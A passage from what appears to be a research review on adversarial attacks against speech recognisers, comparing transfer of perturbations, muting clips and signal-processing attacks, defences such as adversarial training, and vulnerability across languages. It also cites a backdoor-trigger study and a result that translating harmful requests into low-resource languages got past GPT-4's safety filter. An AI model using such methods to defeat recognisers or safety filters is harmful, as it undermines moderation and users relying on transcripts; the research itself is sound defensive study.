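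Character error rates are more informative here because they leave more room for differences. On the five undefended recognisers, they rose from 2.7–6.4% to 44.7–56.5%. The share of correct characters lost (ignoring insertions) was 43% in Portuguese, 45% in Polish, 49% in Finnish and Vietnamese, and 54% in Arabic. It was lowest in the two languages with the most accurate recognisers and highest in the one with the least accurate, but five languages are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from other differences between the languages.

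Nafez and colleagues call the Finnish and Vietnamese tests extremely low-resource, which is true of the speech used for fine-tuning but not of what the public model had already learned. Before any fine-tuning, the model got about four in five Finnish words and nearly three in four Vietnamese words right, better than in Arabic. The large Whisper model does better still. The experiment shows that the attack works when a developer has little speech to add, but not whether it works when the public model recognises the language poorly.

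Attacking a fine-tuned Hausa recogniser through plain Whisper would be a better test. Plain Whisper gets most Hausa words wrong, so its loss on a correct transcript is already high, and its gradient may poorly reflect what a good Hausa recogniser relies on. Fine-tuning also has to change the model's behaviour much more for Hausa than for Finnish. Both would weaken the attack. But most of the encoder's sound processing may survive fine-tuning, and a perturbation that disrupts it could work no matter how badly plain Whisper transcribes the language.

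More fine-tuning gave little extra protection against attacks in a language the public model could already transcribe. The researchers trained two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament and attacked them at regular intervals during training. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, accuracy on clean speech improved steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%. Since the models could already transcribe Polish, even this much training may have left their gradients similar to those of the public versions, so the result is weak evidence about Hausa.

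### Defending a fine-tuned recogniser

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly computes attacks on the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the attacked speech correctly. In the main comparison of four models and three languages, adversarial training cut the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues argue that it wastes effort on perturbations that an attacker without access to the private model would never find.

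Their own method, TransferBreaker, concentrates on perturbations that are likely to carry over from the public model. It computes some of its training attacks on the public model alone and others from a mixture of the public and private gradients. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) + 4\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h(x+\delta)-h_{\text{public}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

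The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and attacked speech. In the third term, $h$ is the output of the private model's encoder, a list of $d$ numbers, and $h_{\text{public}}$ is the corresponding output of the unchanged public model. This term pulls the encoding of attacked speech towards the public model's encoding of the same speech without the attack. The idea is that if the attack hardly changes the encoder's output, the later stages of the recogniser won't make many more errors.

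TransferBreaker reduced the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, undoing about 85% of the added errors. It also raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, which was still better than the public models' average of 24.5%. Training the medium Whisper model with it on 30 hours of Polish took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with less than two hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

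Cleaning the audio before transcription was less effective. With a noise-removal network, the medium Whisper model still had error rates of 64.2% in Polish and 62.5% in Portuguese under attack. A stronger method, using a generative model to reconstruct the speech, lowered these to 51.8% and 54.4% but raised the error rates on unattacked audio to 23.1% and 29.4%.

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can do better by training a substitute recogniser with the same defence and computing the perturbation on that. Nafez and colleagues simulated this in Polish and Portuguese, with a public collection of audiobooks as the attacker's training data. The average error rate rose to 43.1%, only slightly below the 45.0% that ordinary adversarial training allowed in the same test. For the Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers, they also compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

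| What the attacker has | Error rate under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| The public model only | 22–33 |
| A substitute trained on other speech in the language | 41–49 |
| A substitute trained on the developer's own speech | 45–53 |
| The private model itself | 55–61 |

The attacker's gains come mostly from having a substitute, and access to the developer's own data adds only about 4 or 5 points. But training a substitute requires transcribed speech in the language. Polish and Portuguese have large public collections, while in many low-resource languages the developer may own the only substantial recordings. Keeping those recordings private could make the defence stronger than it was in these tests. However, developers of recognisers for such languages usually benefit from publishing their data, because it helps others build better recognisers.

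### Transfer between unlike recognisers

Attacks often fail when the attacker computes them on a model unrelated to the target. Xie and colleagues tested their attack on live English speech against recognisers it was not trained on. The version trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised the error rate of HuBERT, a similar recogniser with a different training method, from about 2% to as much as 19%. This was roughly half the error rate it caused on wav2vec 2.0. A version trained on HuBERT raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0 to only 12%. Against the small Whisper model, none of the four variants changed the error rate by more than about 1.5 points from the 4% measured on clean speech.

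Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take in the raw waveform and assign probabilities to characters frame by frame. Whisper takes in frequency features, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to make up for a damaged sound. It was also trained on far more transcribed speech. Xie and colleagues suggest all three differences as reasons for the failure, but their experiment can't show which one matters because Whisper differs from the other models in all three ways at once.

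In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between recognisers in the opposite direction, from the small Whisper model to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Most standard attacks transferred poorly, and many left the error rate close to that for unaltered speech. But their own attack, which modifies learned features of the speech and rebuilds the audio from them, produced error rates of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got only 5.5% of words wrong.

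The gap between architectures therefore doesn't protect recognisers reliably, though it may be wider than these two figures suggest. The features came from WavLM, a speech model of the same general kind as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which may have made those recognisers easier to fool. Rebuilding the audio can also cause errors by itself. With the attack switched off, the small Whisper model had an error rate of 6.6% on rebuilt audio, close to its normal rate, but Liao and colleagues don't give this figure for the other two recognisers. Their study covers only English and Mandarin.

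A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either. When Raina and colleagues played muting clips learned on one size of Whisper to another size, the clips never worked. They argue that models have to represent ordinary words in similar ways because those words have sounds, but each model can represent the end-of-text token differently because it has none. To check this, they compared how tokens relate to each other in one model with how they relate in another. They expected a shared muting sound to be possible only if the difference between the two models for the end-of-text token was at most two standard deviations above the average difference for ordinary words.

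Their figures support this explanation for the English-only models, where five of the six pairs exceeded the limit. Four of the six multilingual pairs were within it, but clips learned on one model in those pairs still had no effect on the other. There may be a sound that works on more than one model but that training on a single model is unlikely to find. When the researchers trained one clip on three English-only models together, it muted two of them on more than 98% of recordings and the third on none.

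The contrast with fine-tuned recognisers suggests that coming from the same trained model matters more for transfer than having a similar design. A fine-tuned copy of Whisper starts with the original's parameters, whereas different sizes of Whisper learned theirs separately. The experiments used different attacks and languages, so their error rates can't be compared directly. Gradient attacks may also transfer between Whisper sizes more easily than muting clips do, because muting clips depend on one artificial token.

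This could be a particular problem for low-resource languages, because their developers have few public models to start from and can seldom afford to train their own. An attacker can try the likely parent models in turn, or optimise one perturbation against several. Nafez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the parent model. A standard attack would probably be much weaker if the attacker guessed wrong, for example by using Whisper to attack a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0.

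## Whether a more accurate recogniser is harder to attack

Training on up to 1,000 hours of extra Polish speech made two recognisers steadily more accurate, but perturbations computed on the public models still ruined their transcripts. This goes against the assumption, common among researchers, that a more accurate recogniser is harder to attack. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), for example, tests two of Whisper's smallest models against an attack that suppresses part of the transcript, and describes them as less robust than the larger models.

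Less accurate recognisers may be easier to attack, in which case attacks should work best in languages with little training data. But accuracy may protect against ordinary noise and not against a perturbation computed to cause errors. Markert and colleagues also raise the possibility that the language itself matters, so that a German and an English recogniser of equal accuracy might not be equally easy to attack.

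A simplified model shows how accuracy and resistance can come apart. Suppose a recogniser scores the right word higher than its nearest rival by a margin $m$. The transcript changes once a perturbation pushes $m$ below zero. If the margin falls at a steady rate, the smallest perturbation that does this has the magnitude

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert_2}$$

The clean error rate depends only on how often the margin $m$ is positive, while resistance to attack also depends on how large $m$ is and how steeply an attacker can make it fall. For example, if two recognisers both get a word right on clean audio, one with a margin of 4 and a gradient of 400 fails at a perturbation magnitude of 0.01, while one with a margin of 1 and a gradient of 50 fails at 0.02. More training may both widen the margin and steepen the gradient, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

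### A German and an English recogniser

Markert and colleagues attacked two versions of DeepSpeech. They took the standard English model and trained the German one themselves.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech (hours) | 1,000 | 162 |
| Clean error rate (%) | 8.26 | 15.1 |
| Text behind the language model (million sentences) | 220 | 8 |

Both error rates come from earlier tests, and the German one belongs to a model that other researchers had trained in the same way.

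Each attack began with 1,000 steps of Carlini and Wagner's targeted method. Another 4,000 steps then reshaped the noise to make it harder to hear, using psychoacoustic hiding as in the attack on Lingvo. A loud sound stops people from hearing quieter ones at similar frequencies, so the attack moves the noise to where the speech will cover it.

The attacks came in four sets of 40. In one set, the target was an unrelated sentence of about the same length as the original. In another it was one and a half times as long, and in a third it was half as long. In the last set, the target was the original sentence with a negation inserted, which could cancel a spoken command.

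Before the noise was hidden, 159 of 160 attacks succeeded in each language. The English failure was an attempt to turn "Poor Alice" into an eight-word order to open a door and shut down an alarm, and the recording may have been too short for it. After the noise was hidden, one more attack failed in English and no more failed in German.

Because the success rates were so high, Markert and colleagues had to compare effort instead. For each set, they recorded how many steps the attack needed for its first success and for its best one, how loud the noise was, and how large a perturbation the attack required. German was significantly easier to attack in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and English was easier in one. Attacks on the German recogniser usually succeeded in fewer steps and with quieter noise.

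After the attack hid the noise, only four of 16 comparisons between the languages were significant. English was easier to attack in three of them and German in one. Markert and colleagues conclude that the two recognisers are equally robust to hidden noise. This is too strong, because the rank-based test in their appendix, which is less sensitive to extreme values, showed a significant difference in all four sets in how well the attack hid the noise. On average, the German noise was better hidden in three sets and the English noise in the fourth.

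They also suggest that noise is harder to hide in German, because the attack often put more weight on hiding it there. But they define a high weight as the sign of a strong attack that still works when the noise is hidden, which would suggest that noise is easier to hide in German.

In a smaller test, Markert and colleagues tried to change a single speech sound so that one real word became another, such as "Frau" (woman) becoming "frei" (free) in German, or "can" becoming "con" in English. With 21 examples per language, the English words took less work to change. They suggest that this is because German spelling follows pronunciation more closely. But they had too few examples for a statistical test and had to construct each one by hand, so the English words they chose may have been easier to change.

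### Why one model per language is not enough

The two recognisers differ in much more than language. The English one had six times as much training speech, 27 times as much text for its language model, and about half the errors. If these effects simply add up, the difference in attack effort is

$$D = \beta_{\text{error}}\,\Delta_{\text{error}} + \beta_{\text{speech}}\,\Delta_{\text{speech}} + \beta_{\text{text}}\,\Delta_{\text{text}} + \lambda$$

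Each $\Delta$ is a known difference between the recognisers, each $\beta$ is the unknown effect of that difference, and $\lambda$ is the unknown effect of the language itself. The experiment gives only one value of $D$ for each measure of effort, which is not enough to find four unknowns. The attack on German might have succeeded sooner only because the German recogniser was less accurate, or only because something about the language helps the attacker.

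Significance tests don't solve this, because the 40 attacks in a set all measure the same two recognisers. A tiny p-value shows that those two recognisers differ, but it doesn't show that the difference comes from German and English. Two English models trained on the same data from different random starting points might also differ significantly. Attacking 4,000 recordings instead of 40 would only measure the difference between the same two models more precisely.

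Markert and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't explain their results, since German was easier to attack with one method and apparently harder with others. That may be right, but other differences between the German and English tests could still have affected the results. For example, they describe the German recordings as cleaner than the English ones. They also call for research on how accuracy relates to vulnerability.

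A better experiment needs several recognisers per language, some matched for accuracy across languages and others differing in accuracy within one language. Fine-tuning makes the within-language comparison easy to set up. In *GhostWord* (2026), which studies hidden triggers planted in training data, ordinary fine-tuning cut the small Whisper model's error rate in Lithuanian from 81.9% to 30.2%. Using the same gradient method to attack the model before and after fine-tuning would test two very different levels of accuracy with the same language, model size and design. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of accuracy from other effects of fine-tuning.

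### Whisper from tiny to large

The Whisper models share the same training data and general design but differ in size. Olivier and Raj attacked all five sizes on English audiobooks. They also attacked a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit, which was trained on about 1,000 hours of speech, compared with Whisper's 680,000. The table gives word error rates in per cent, except for the last column, which counts how many of 17 recordings the recogniser transcribed as the attacker's sentence.

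| Recogniser | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Random noise, 0 dB | Untargeted attack, 35 dB | Targeted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 103 | 14 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 90.3 | 13 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 | 9 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 49.5 | 11 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 | 14 |
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 17 |

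Under the untargeted attack, performance improved with each step up in model size. Larger models had a smaller percentage-point rise in error and lost a smaller share of the words they had transcribed correctly. The large model did worse than the tiny one only in the ratio of attacked to clean error (28-fold against 18-fold). It still got nearly half the words wrong, so its advantage would matter little to anyone relying on the transcript.

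Larger Whisper models are generally also more accurate, so this ranking alone doesn't show which property helps. Comparisons with the English-only versions weakly suggest that size matters more than accuracy. The tiny English-only model had the same clean error rate as the multilingual base model, 3.4%, but about half as many parameters, and it did worse under attack (99.0% against 90.3%). The two tiny models are the same size and had clean error rates of 3.4% and 5.8%, but they were only four points apart under attack. This evidence is weak because the test used 75 recordings, and even the two small models, which are nearly identical in size and accuracy, were eight points apart under attack.

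The SpeechBrain model is a more informative comparison, with roughly the accuracy of Whisper small but about 700 times less training speech. The untargeted attack degraded the two models almost exactly as much. Under random noise, SpeechBrain did far worse, at 89.1% against 52.0% for Whisper small. However, SpeechBrain was trained on the same audiobook collection that supplied the test, so the two models are probably not equally accurate on other speech.

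The margin model helps explain how more training data can protect against random noise but not against a gradient attack. A perturbation that follows the gradient of $m$ is directed entirely at lowering the margin. Random noise is spread over all directions, and for a recording of $N$ numbers, only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its magnitude lies along the gradient. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 numbers, so random noise would have to be about 400 times larger, or 52 dB louder, to lower the margin as much. Real recognisers aren't this simple, but the calculation shows why varied training speech can make a recogniser robust to typical noise and still leave a few directions in which an attacker can lower the margin steeply.

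Targeted success did not fall steadily with model size. The large model transcribed the audio as the attacker's sentence as often as the tiny one did, and the small model was the most resistant, though a gap of five recordings out of 17 could easily be chance. The attack needed a louder perturbation on the larger multilingual models, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB for the large model and 36.6 dB for the tiny one. The English-only models showed no such trend. The reported averages for successful attacks on the medium and large models are also below 30 dB, which contradicts the paper's stated rule that a targeted attack counts as successful only above that level.

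### Similar accuracy, different design

In their earlier study, Olivier and Raj held the training data almost constant and varied the recognisers' design. Six of their seven recognisers were trained on the same 960 hours of English audiobooks, and the seventh, a version of wav2vec 2.0, was fine-tuned on 100 of those hours. They ran two attacks on 100 recordings: the targeted attack of Carlini and Wagner, and an untargeted "genetic" attack that uses no gradients. The genetic attack tries many random perturbations, keeps the most damaging ones and recombines them.

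| Recogniser | Clean error (%) | Targeted success (%) | Targeted attack, SNR (dB) | Error after genetic attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder and decoder | 5.02 | 66 | 14 | 25.49 |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.15 | 91 | 23 | 24.27 |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 4.11 | 100 | 37 | 21.60 |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5.88 | 100 | 40 | 20.63 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | 6.27 | 100 | 35 | 13.19 |
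| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.53 | 100 | 35 | 16.63 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85 | 100 | 32 | 11.08 |

Accuracy predicts almost nothing about how well the targeted attack works. The attack always succeeded against the most accurate recogniser, using noise that was hard to hear, while the recogniser that was hardest to attack had a fairly high error rate on unaltered recordings. The two encoder-only recognisers, one using the older LSTM design and the other the newer Transformer design, had nearly the same accuracy, but the attack on the LSTM needed a perturbation with about seven times the amplitude and still failed on 9% of recordings.

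The two ordinary wav2vec 2.0 models nearly provide the comparison that the German and English experiment lacked. They share a language, a design and their initial training, but one was fine-tuned on more speech, which nearly halved its error rate on clean audio. The targeted attack succeeded every time on both models, at the same loudness. The genetic attack raised the more accurate model's error rate by 13 points and the other's by 7.

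The LSTMs were harder to attack than the Transformers when the attack was targeted, but easier when Olivier and Raj used untargeted projected gradient descent. They also suspect that recognisers with a decoder seem resistant partly because their depth can give the attacker unhelpful gradients. If so, a better attack might succeed.

### English and Spanish in one benchmark

Shah and colleagues tested far more recognisers in *Speech Robust Bench*. The more accurate ones tended to degrade less under ordinary distortion, but this relationship was much weaker under adversarial attack. Larger models were generally more robust, and the number of training hours made little difference.

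In their main English table, accuracy even appears to be a disadvantage. Perturbations computed for each recording raised the error rates of the three most accurate of the nine recognisers, all from Nvidia, by 62 to 71 percentage points, but raised that of the least accurate, wav2vec 2.0 large, by only 31. But these averages don't all cover the same speech. The figure for Canary, one of the Nvidia models, comes from audiobooks only, whereas those for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 also include recorded talks. The next table uses the detailed results to separate audiobooks from talks. It gives the rises in percentage points, averaged over attacks at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB.

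| Recogniser | Audiobooks, clean error (%) | Audiobooks, rise | Talks, clean error (%) | Talks, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.7 | 61.7 | 10.2 | not given |
| HuBERT XL | 2.1 | 54.4 | 14.7 | 19.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 63.6 |
| Whisper base | 5.9 | 96.7 | 13.3 | 80.3 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 15.1 | 62.9 | 38.0 | 51.5 |
| MMS | 15.4 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 53.1 |

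On audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large were about equally vulnerable. wav2vec 2.0's advantage came almost entirely from the talks, where it lost about 21% of its correct words and Whisper lost 72% (ignoring insertions). Both recognisers made more errors on clean talks than on clean audiobooks. If weak recognition made attacks easier, both should have been more vulnerable on the talks, but only Whisper was.

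Which recogniser appears more vulnerable also depends on the measure of success. On talks, the attack raised DeepSpeech's error rate by less than it raised Whisper large's, but DeepSpeech had recognised fewer words correctly before the attack and lost a larger share of them (83%).

The order of recognisers by vulnerability can also reverse with the type of attack. Perturbations computed for each recording added 88.5 points on average for Whisper base, making it the most vulnerable of the nine recognisers in the main English table. A single universal perturbation, learned for that model from other recordings, added only 2.7 points, the smallest rise in the table.

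The Spanish results are the clearest evidence against a simple link between accuracy and resistance to attack. The last column shows the share of correct words lost, ignoring insertions.

| Recogniser | Clean error (%) | Rise under attack (points) | Correct words lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3.2 | 84.3 | 87 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.8 | 65.0 | 69 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 6.8 | 71.0 | 76 |
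| Whisper base | 14.8 | 159.5 | not meaningful |
| MMS | 15.7 | 53.8 | 64 |
| Whisper tiny | 23.3 | 269.9 | not meaningful |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 25.7 | 33.8 | 45 |

Wav2vec 2.0 base, the least accurate recogniser, lost the smallest share of its correct words, so its small rise in error rate isn't only because it had fewer correct words to lose. Whisper tiny had almost the same error rate on clean audio but by far the largest rise. A recogniser that gets a quarter of Spanish words wrong can therefore have a small rise or a very large one, depending on its design. Part of Whisper tiny's rise is extra text that nobody spoke, but that doesn't explain why wav2vec 2.0 base kept more than half of its correct words.

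### Signs of an effect of language

Four of Shah and colleagues' recognisers handle both English and Spanish, which allows a better test of the effect of language than comparing a separate model for each. The attack did more damage to all four (Canary, MMS and the large and base versions of Whisper) on Spanish audiobooks than on English ones. Canary and Whisper were also less accurate on clean Spanish, which could explain the difference. But MMS had almost equal error rates on clean speech, at 15.4% in English and 15.7% in Spanish, and it still lost 64% of its correct words under attack in Spanish, compared with 53% in English.

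This is modest evidence that something other than accuracy differs between the languages. It comes from a single recogniser, and the speakers and recordings were different. MMS also adds a small, separately trained component for each language, so the network was not exactly the same for both.

Nafez and colleagues compare three languages with similar amounts of fine-tuning speech. The following character error rates and losses in per cent are averages over their four fine-tuned recognisers in each language.

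| Language | Clean character error | Correct characters lost |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.6 | 41 |
| Portuguese | 4.2 | 47 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 50 |

The losses increase with the clean error rate, as would be expected if less accurate recognisers are easier to attack. The correlation across all 12 recognisers is about 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. However, all four recognisers made the fewest errors in Polish and the most in Arabic, so the correlation could reflect differences between the languages rather than accuracy.

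A recogniser's accuracy does not fully explain how much it loses under attack. Wav2vec 2.0 had nearly the same clean character error rate in Portuguese (5.2%) as in Arabic (5.4%), but it lost 57% of its correct characters in Portuguese and 51% in Arabic. In Polish, Whisper turbo, a large model adapted for speed, lost 31%, while MMS, which was slightly more accurate, lost 43%. Differences between recognisers within one language were as large as the average differences between languages. The attacks also had to transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned copy, so the losses depend partly on how much fine-tuning had changed each model.

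### Making a recogniser less accurate but harder to attack

Developers can make a recogniser harder to attack but less accurate. In Nafez and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training more than halved the average error rate under attack, but raised the error rate on unattacked speech from 16.4% to 20.3%.

Olivier and Raj found a similar trade-off with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to every recording before transcription. Moderate noise raised Whisper base's error rate on clean English audiobooks from 3.4% to 9.6%, but lowered its error rate under the 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%. Stronger noise raised the clean error rate to 18.9% with no further benefit.

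In the margin model, adversarial training lowers the gradient at the expense of some margin. A recogniser trained this way can therefore be harder to attack than one with a lower clean error rate, and comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss the most important difference between them.

Resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Liao and colleagues found that clips like those that mute Whisper caused a word error rate of 99.52% on an undefended recogniser but had almost no effect after adversarial training. Their own attack, which modifies learned speech features, still caused high error rates in the defended models.

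### From "harder" recognisers to "weaker" ones

Attackers who can't access the target recogniser may prefer to make their audio using one that is hard to fool, hoping it will also fool easier ones. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* gives the following estimates (%) for the version of its attack that uses singular spectrum analysis. Rows show the recogniser the audio was made for, and columns show the recogniser it might also fool.

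| Made for | Google phone | Sphinx | Google standard | Wit | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google phone | 100 | 42 | 78 | 83 | 87 |
| Sphinx | 21 | 100 | 74 | 81 | 80 |
| Google standard | 13 | 22 | 100 | 65 | 70 |
| Wit | 6 | 14 | 10 | 100 | 52 |
| DeepSpeech | 3 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 100 |

Audio made for Google's phone-call model is the most likely to fool other recognisers, and audio made for DeepSpeech the least likely. This ranking reflects "hardness" rather than accuracy, and the paper defines hardness as the average distortion needed to fool a recogniser. In the table, Sphinx is harder than Google's standard recogniser, although it relies mainly on older statistical methods and is unlikely to be more accurate.

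The pattern is also nearly inevitable because the estimates rest on distortion levels alone. Suppose four samples made for recogniser F have distortions of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and four made for recogniser G have distortions of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 5 and 2.5. Three of F's samples reach G's average, so their estimated transfer is 75%. None of G's samples reach F's average, so theirs is 0%. The samples made for F, the "harder" recogniser, therefore get the higher estimate, whether or not any of these samples would really fool the other recogniser.

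The formula gives less than 100% on the diagonal, where every sample fools the recogniser it was made for, because only some of those samples have more distortion than their own average. The estimates may therefore be too low in many cases. A later experiment by Abdullah and colleagues also suggests this. They made Kenansville audio on DeepSpeech, the weakest source in the table, and tested it on recognisers from Google, IBM and Wit. It changed the transcripts far more than audio from either of two gradient attacks on the same model. They used whole sentences and measured how different the transcripts sounded, so their results can't be compared directly with the percentages above.

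Abdullah and colleagues directly measured how well Yeehaw Junction transfers between recognisers, using about 560 recordings of letters, digits and words. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which the second recogniser returned no text.

| Made for | Azure | Google | IBM | Wit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 100 | 93 | 97 | 81 |
| Google | 54 | 100 | 96 | 76 |
| IBM | 31 | 82 | 100 | 64 |
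| Wit | 43 | 76 | 97 | 100 |

Attacks transferred more easily in one direction than the other in five of the six pairs of recognisers, and equally well between Google and Wit. Audio made to attack Microsoft's Azure also worked against IBM's recogniser 97% of the time, but audio made to attack IBM's worked against Azure only 31% of the time. Attacking Azure had required the heaviest clipping of strong frequencies, so recordings made for it were more damaged and harder for the other recognisers to transcribe.

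This still doesn't show whether a more accurate recogniser is harder to attack. In their earlier noise experiments, Abdullah and colleagues kept only recordings that the commercial recognisers transcribed correctly. If they did the same for this test, all four recognisers had an error rate of zero on the undistorted recordings, yet they differed greatly in how much distortion they could tolerate.

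The pattern disappears when the perturbation has a fixed loudness. Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison of designs transferred untargeted gradient attacks between the two ordinary wav2vec 2.0 models at 25 dB. Perturbations made on the less accurate model raised the other's error rate by 81 points, compared with 74 in the opposite direction. Xie and colleagues also found unequal transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, even though both had clean error rates of about 2%. For a signal-processing attack, preparing audio on a "hard" recogniser mostly means distorting the audio more. An attacker could get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold on any recogniser, as long as people can still understand the audio.

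## What this means for speakers of under-served languages

A recogniser that makes many errors is not always easy to attack, but the people who depend on it may still have more to lose than English speakers do. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Speakers of under-served languages already get worse transcripts.
2. Researchers have tested their recognisers less, and attackers may find those recognisers easier to disrupt.
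3. Researchers build and check defences mainly in English.
4. Attacks therefore add to a disadvantage that these speakers already have.

### Worse transcripts before any attack

The first premise is true of general-purpose recognisers such as Whisper, which gets most words wrong in Hausa, Pashto and Amharic. Recognisers trained for one language do better, but they can still be inaccurate on important topics. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers built for the Ghanaian languages Twi, Dagbani and Ewe on 50 recordings per language about adolescent health, and found word error rates between 56% and 64%. The largest collections of transcribed speech in these languages are Bible readings, which contain little vocabulary for topics such as contraception.

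Word error rates can also exaggerate the disadvantage, because even a rate near 100% can come largely from differences in spelling and number format. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) ran five commercial recognisers on spoken Hindi answers to an enrolment form and measured rates of 83% to 101%. When they had a language model discard every mismatch that kept the meaning or sounded similar, the rates fell to between 5.5% and 12.7%. This drop is probably unusually large, since many of the answers were names, dates and phone numbers, which people write in several ways.

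The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes early research on fairness in speech recognition as mostly comparing error rates between groups of speakers. These comparisons can support the first premise, but they don't show what happens when someone causes errors on purpose.

### Less testing, and defences checked in English

Researchers have tested attacks less often on speech recognisers for under-served languages. Most experiments use English, and most of the others use languages such as Spanish, German and Polish, which recognisers transcribe well. It is uncertain whether recognisers for under-served languages are also easier to disrupt. The best evidence that they are comes from the attack on Whisper's language detector, which Olivier and Raj found most damaging in Armenian and Lithuanian. But that attack works only if the recogniser guesses the language, so the operator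 of a health line in Twi could prevent it by setting the language in advance. And among the Spanish recognisers that Shah and colleagues tested, the least accurate lost the smallest share of its correct words under attack.

Open publication may expose these recognisers to attack more than their inaccuracy does. Moore and colleagues published their datasets, model parameters and tools so that developers elsewhere in West and Central Africa could reuse them. An attacker can also download the parameters and use them to compute gradients. Keeping the parameters secret would hold back other developers and would only partly protect a model fine-tuned from a public one.

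The third premise is mostly right. Olivier and Raj tested their defence of Whisper only on English audiobooks, and the tests of added noise against Kenansville also used English. Nafez and colleagues did test TransferBreaker in five other languages, but the public model was more accurate in all five than Whisper is in Hausa. A defence that only adds noise might well work in any language, for the same reason that Kenansville might, though the accuracy lost may differ between languages.

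### Text attacks in 70 languages

The nearest thing to a broad test of the second premise concerns text. Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, attacked language models that sort sentences by topic, in 70 languages. The main attack adapts an English method called TextFooler:

1. Delete each word in turn to find out which ones most affect the model's prediction.
2. Replace the most important words with words of similar meaning.
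3. Stop at the first version that the model assigns to a wrong topic.

A second attack translated each sentence into Zulu and back, relying on translation errors to confuse the model, but it succeeded much less often. In both attacks, Lent used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so the results have the same selection problem as many speech experiments.

The table gives TextFooler's success rates, in per cent, for the 45 languages in the training data of all eight main models. Only eight of these languages are lower-resource, and only seven are higher-resource. Each Goldfish model covers one language, while XLM-R covers 100 and Glot500 covers 511.

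| Model | Wikimedia text: lower-resource | Wikimedia text: higher-resource | Bible text: lower-resource | Bible text: higher-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB of training text | 84 | 77 | 84 | 82 |
| Goldfish, 1,000 MB of training text | 50 | 34 | 65 | 70 |
| XLM-R large | 39 | 26 | 58 | 58 |
| Glot500 | 42 | 33 | 52 | 54 |

All eight models were more vulnerable in the lower-resource languages on Wikimedia text, but on Bible text the gap disappeared or reversed for most of them. A researcher's conclusion about whether scarce data makes models more vulnerable could therefore depend on which dataset they used.

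The smallest single-language models were the easiest to attack. More training text seems to help, but most of the improvement on Wikimedia text comes between the models trained on 5 or 10 MB and those trained on 100 MB or more, which also have about three times as many parameters. Lent concludes that both size and multilingual training matter, and that developers can't build large single-language models for most languages because the text doesn't exist.

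The attacks were often noticeable. TextFooler normally filters its replacements with grammar and similarity tools that most of these languages lack, so Lent left those steps out. Speakers of eight languages checked 80 altered sentences and found that 75 still belonged to the original topic but only 29 were fluent and grammatical.

Sorting sentences by topic is very different from transcribing speech, so these figures can't replace an experiment on Hausa audio. Lent's more useful point for speech is that researchers should study the security of low-resource languages "in their own right", for the sake of the people who speak them. Earlier researchers mostly treated these languages as a means of attack. In one experiment that Lent cites, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safety filter 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% for requests in English.

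Preventing attacks can conflict with serving speakers of under-served languages. A company worried only about its safety filter could refuse all requests in Zulu, which would close the loophole but deny Zulu speakers the service. A video platform could block any audio it can't transcribe reliably. That would stop people from evading moderation with altered speech, but it would also shut out people who speak languages the recogniser handles badly. Lent also argues that languages with weak support endanger the whole public. This may persuade companies to act, but it gives them no reason to improve that support rather than block those languages.

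### Whether attackers have much to gain

One objection to the conclusion is that people use a poor recogniser for fewer tasks, so an attacker gains less by disrupting it. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a systematic review, reports that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant recognise no African languages. An attacker can't hijack voice commands in a language the assistant doesn't recognise. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) presents a recogniser for Garhwali, a language of northern India, whose best word error rate is about 47%, and cautions against using it for official, legal or medical speech.

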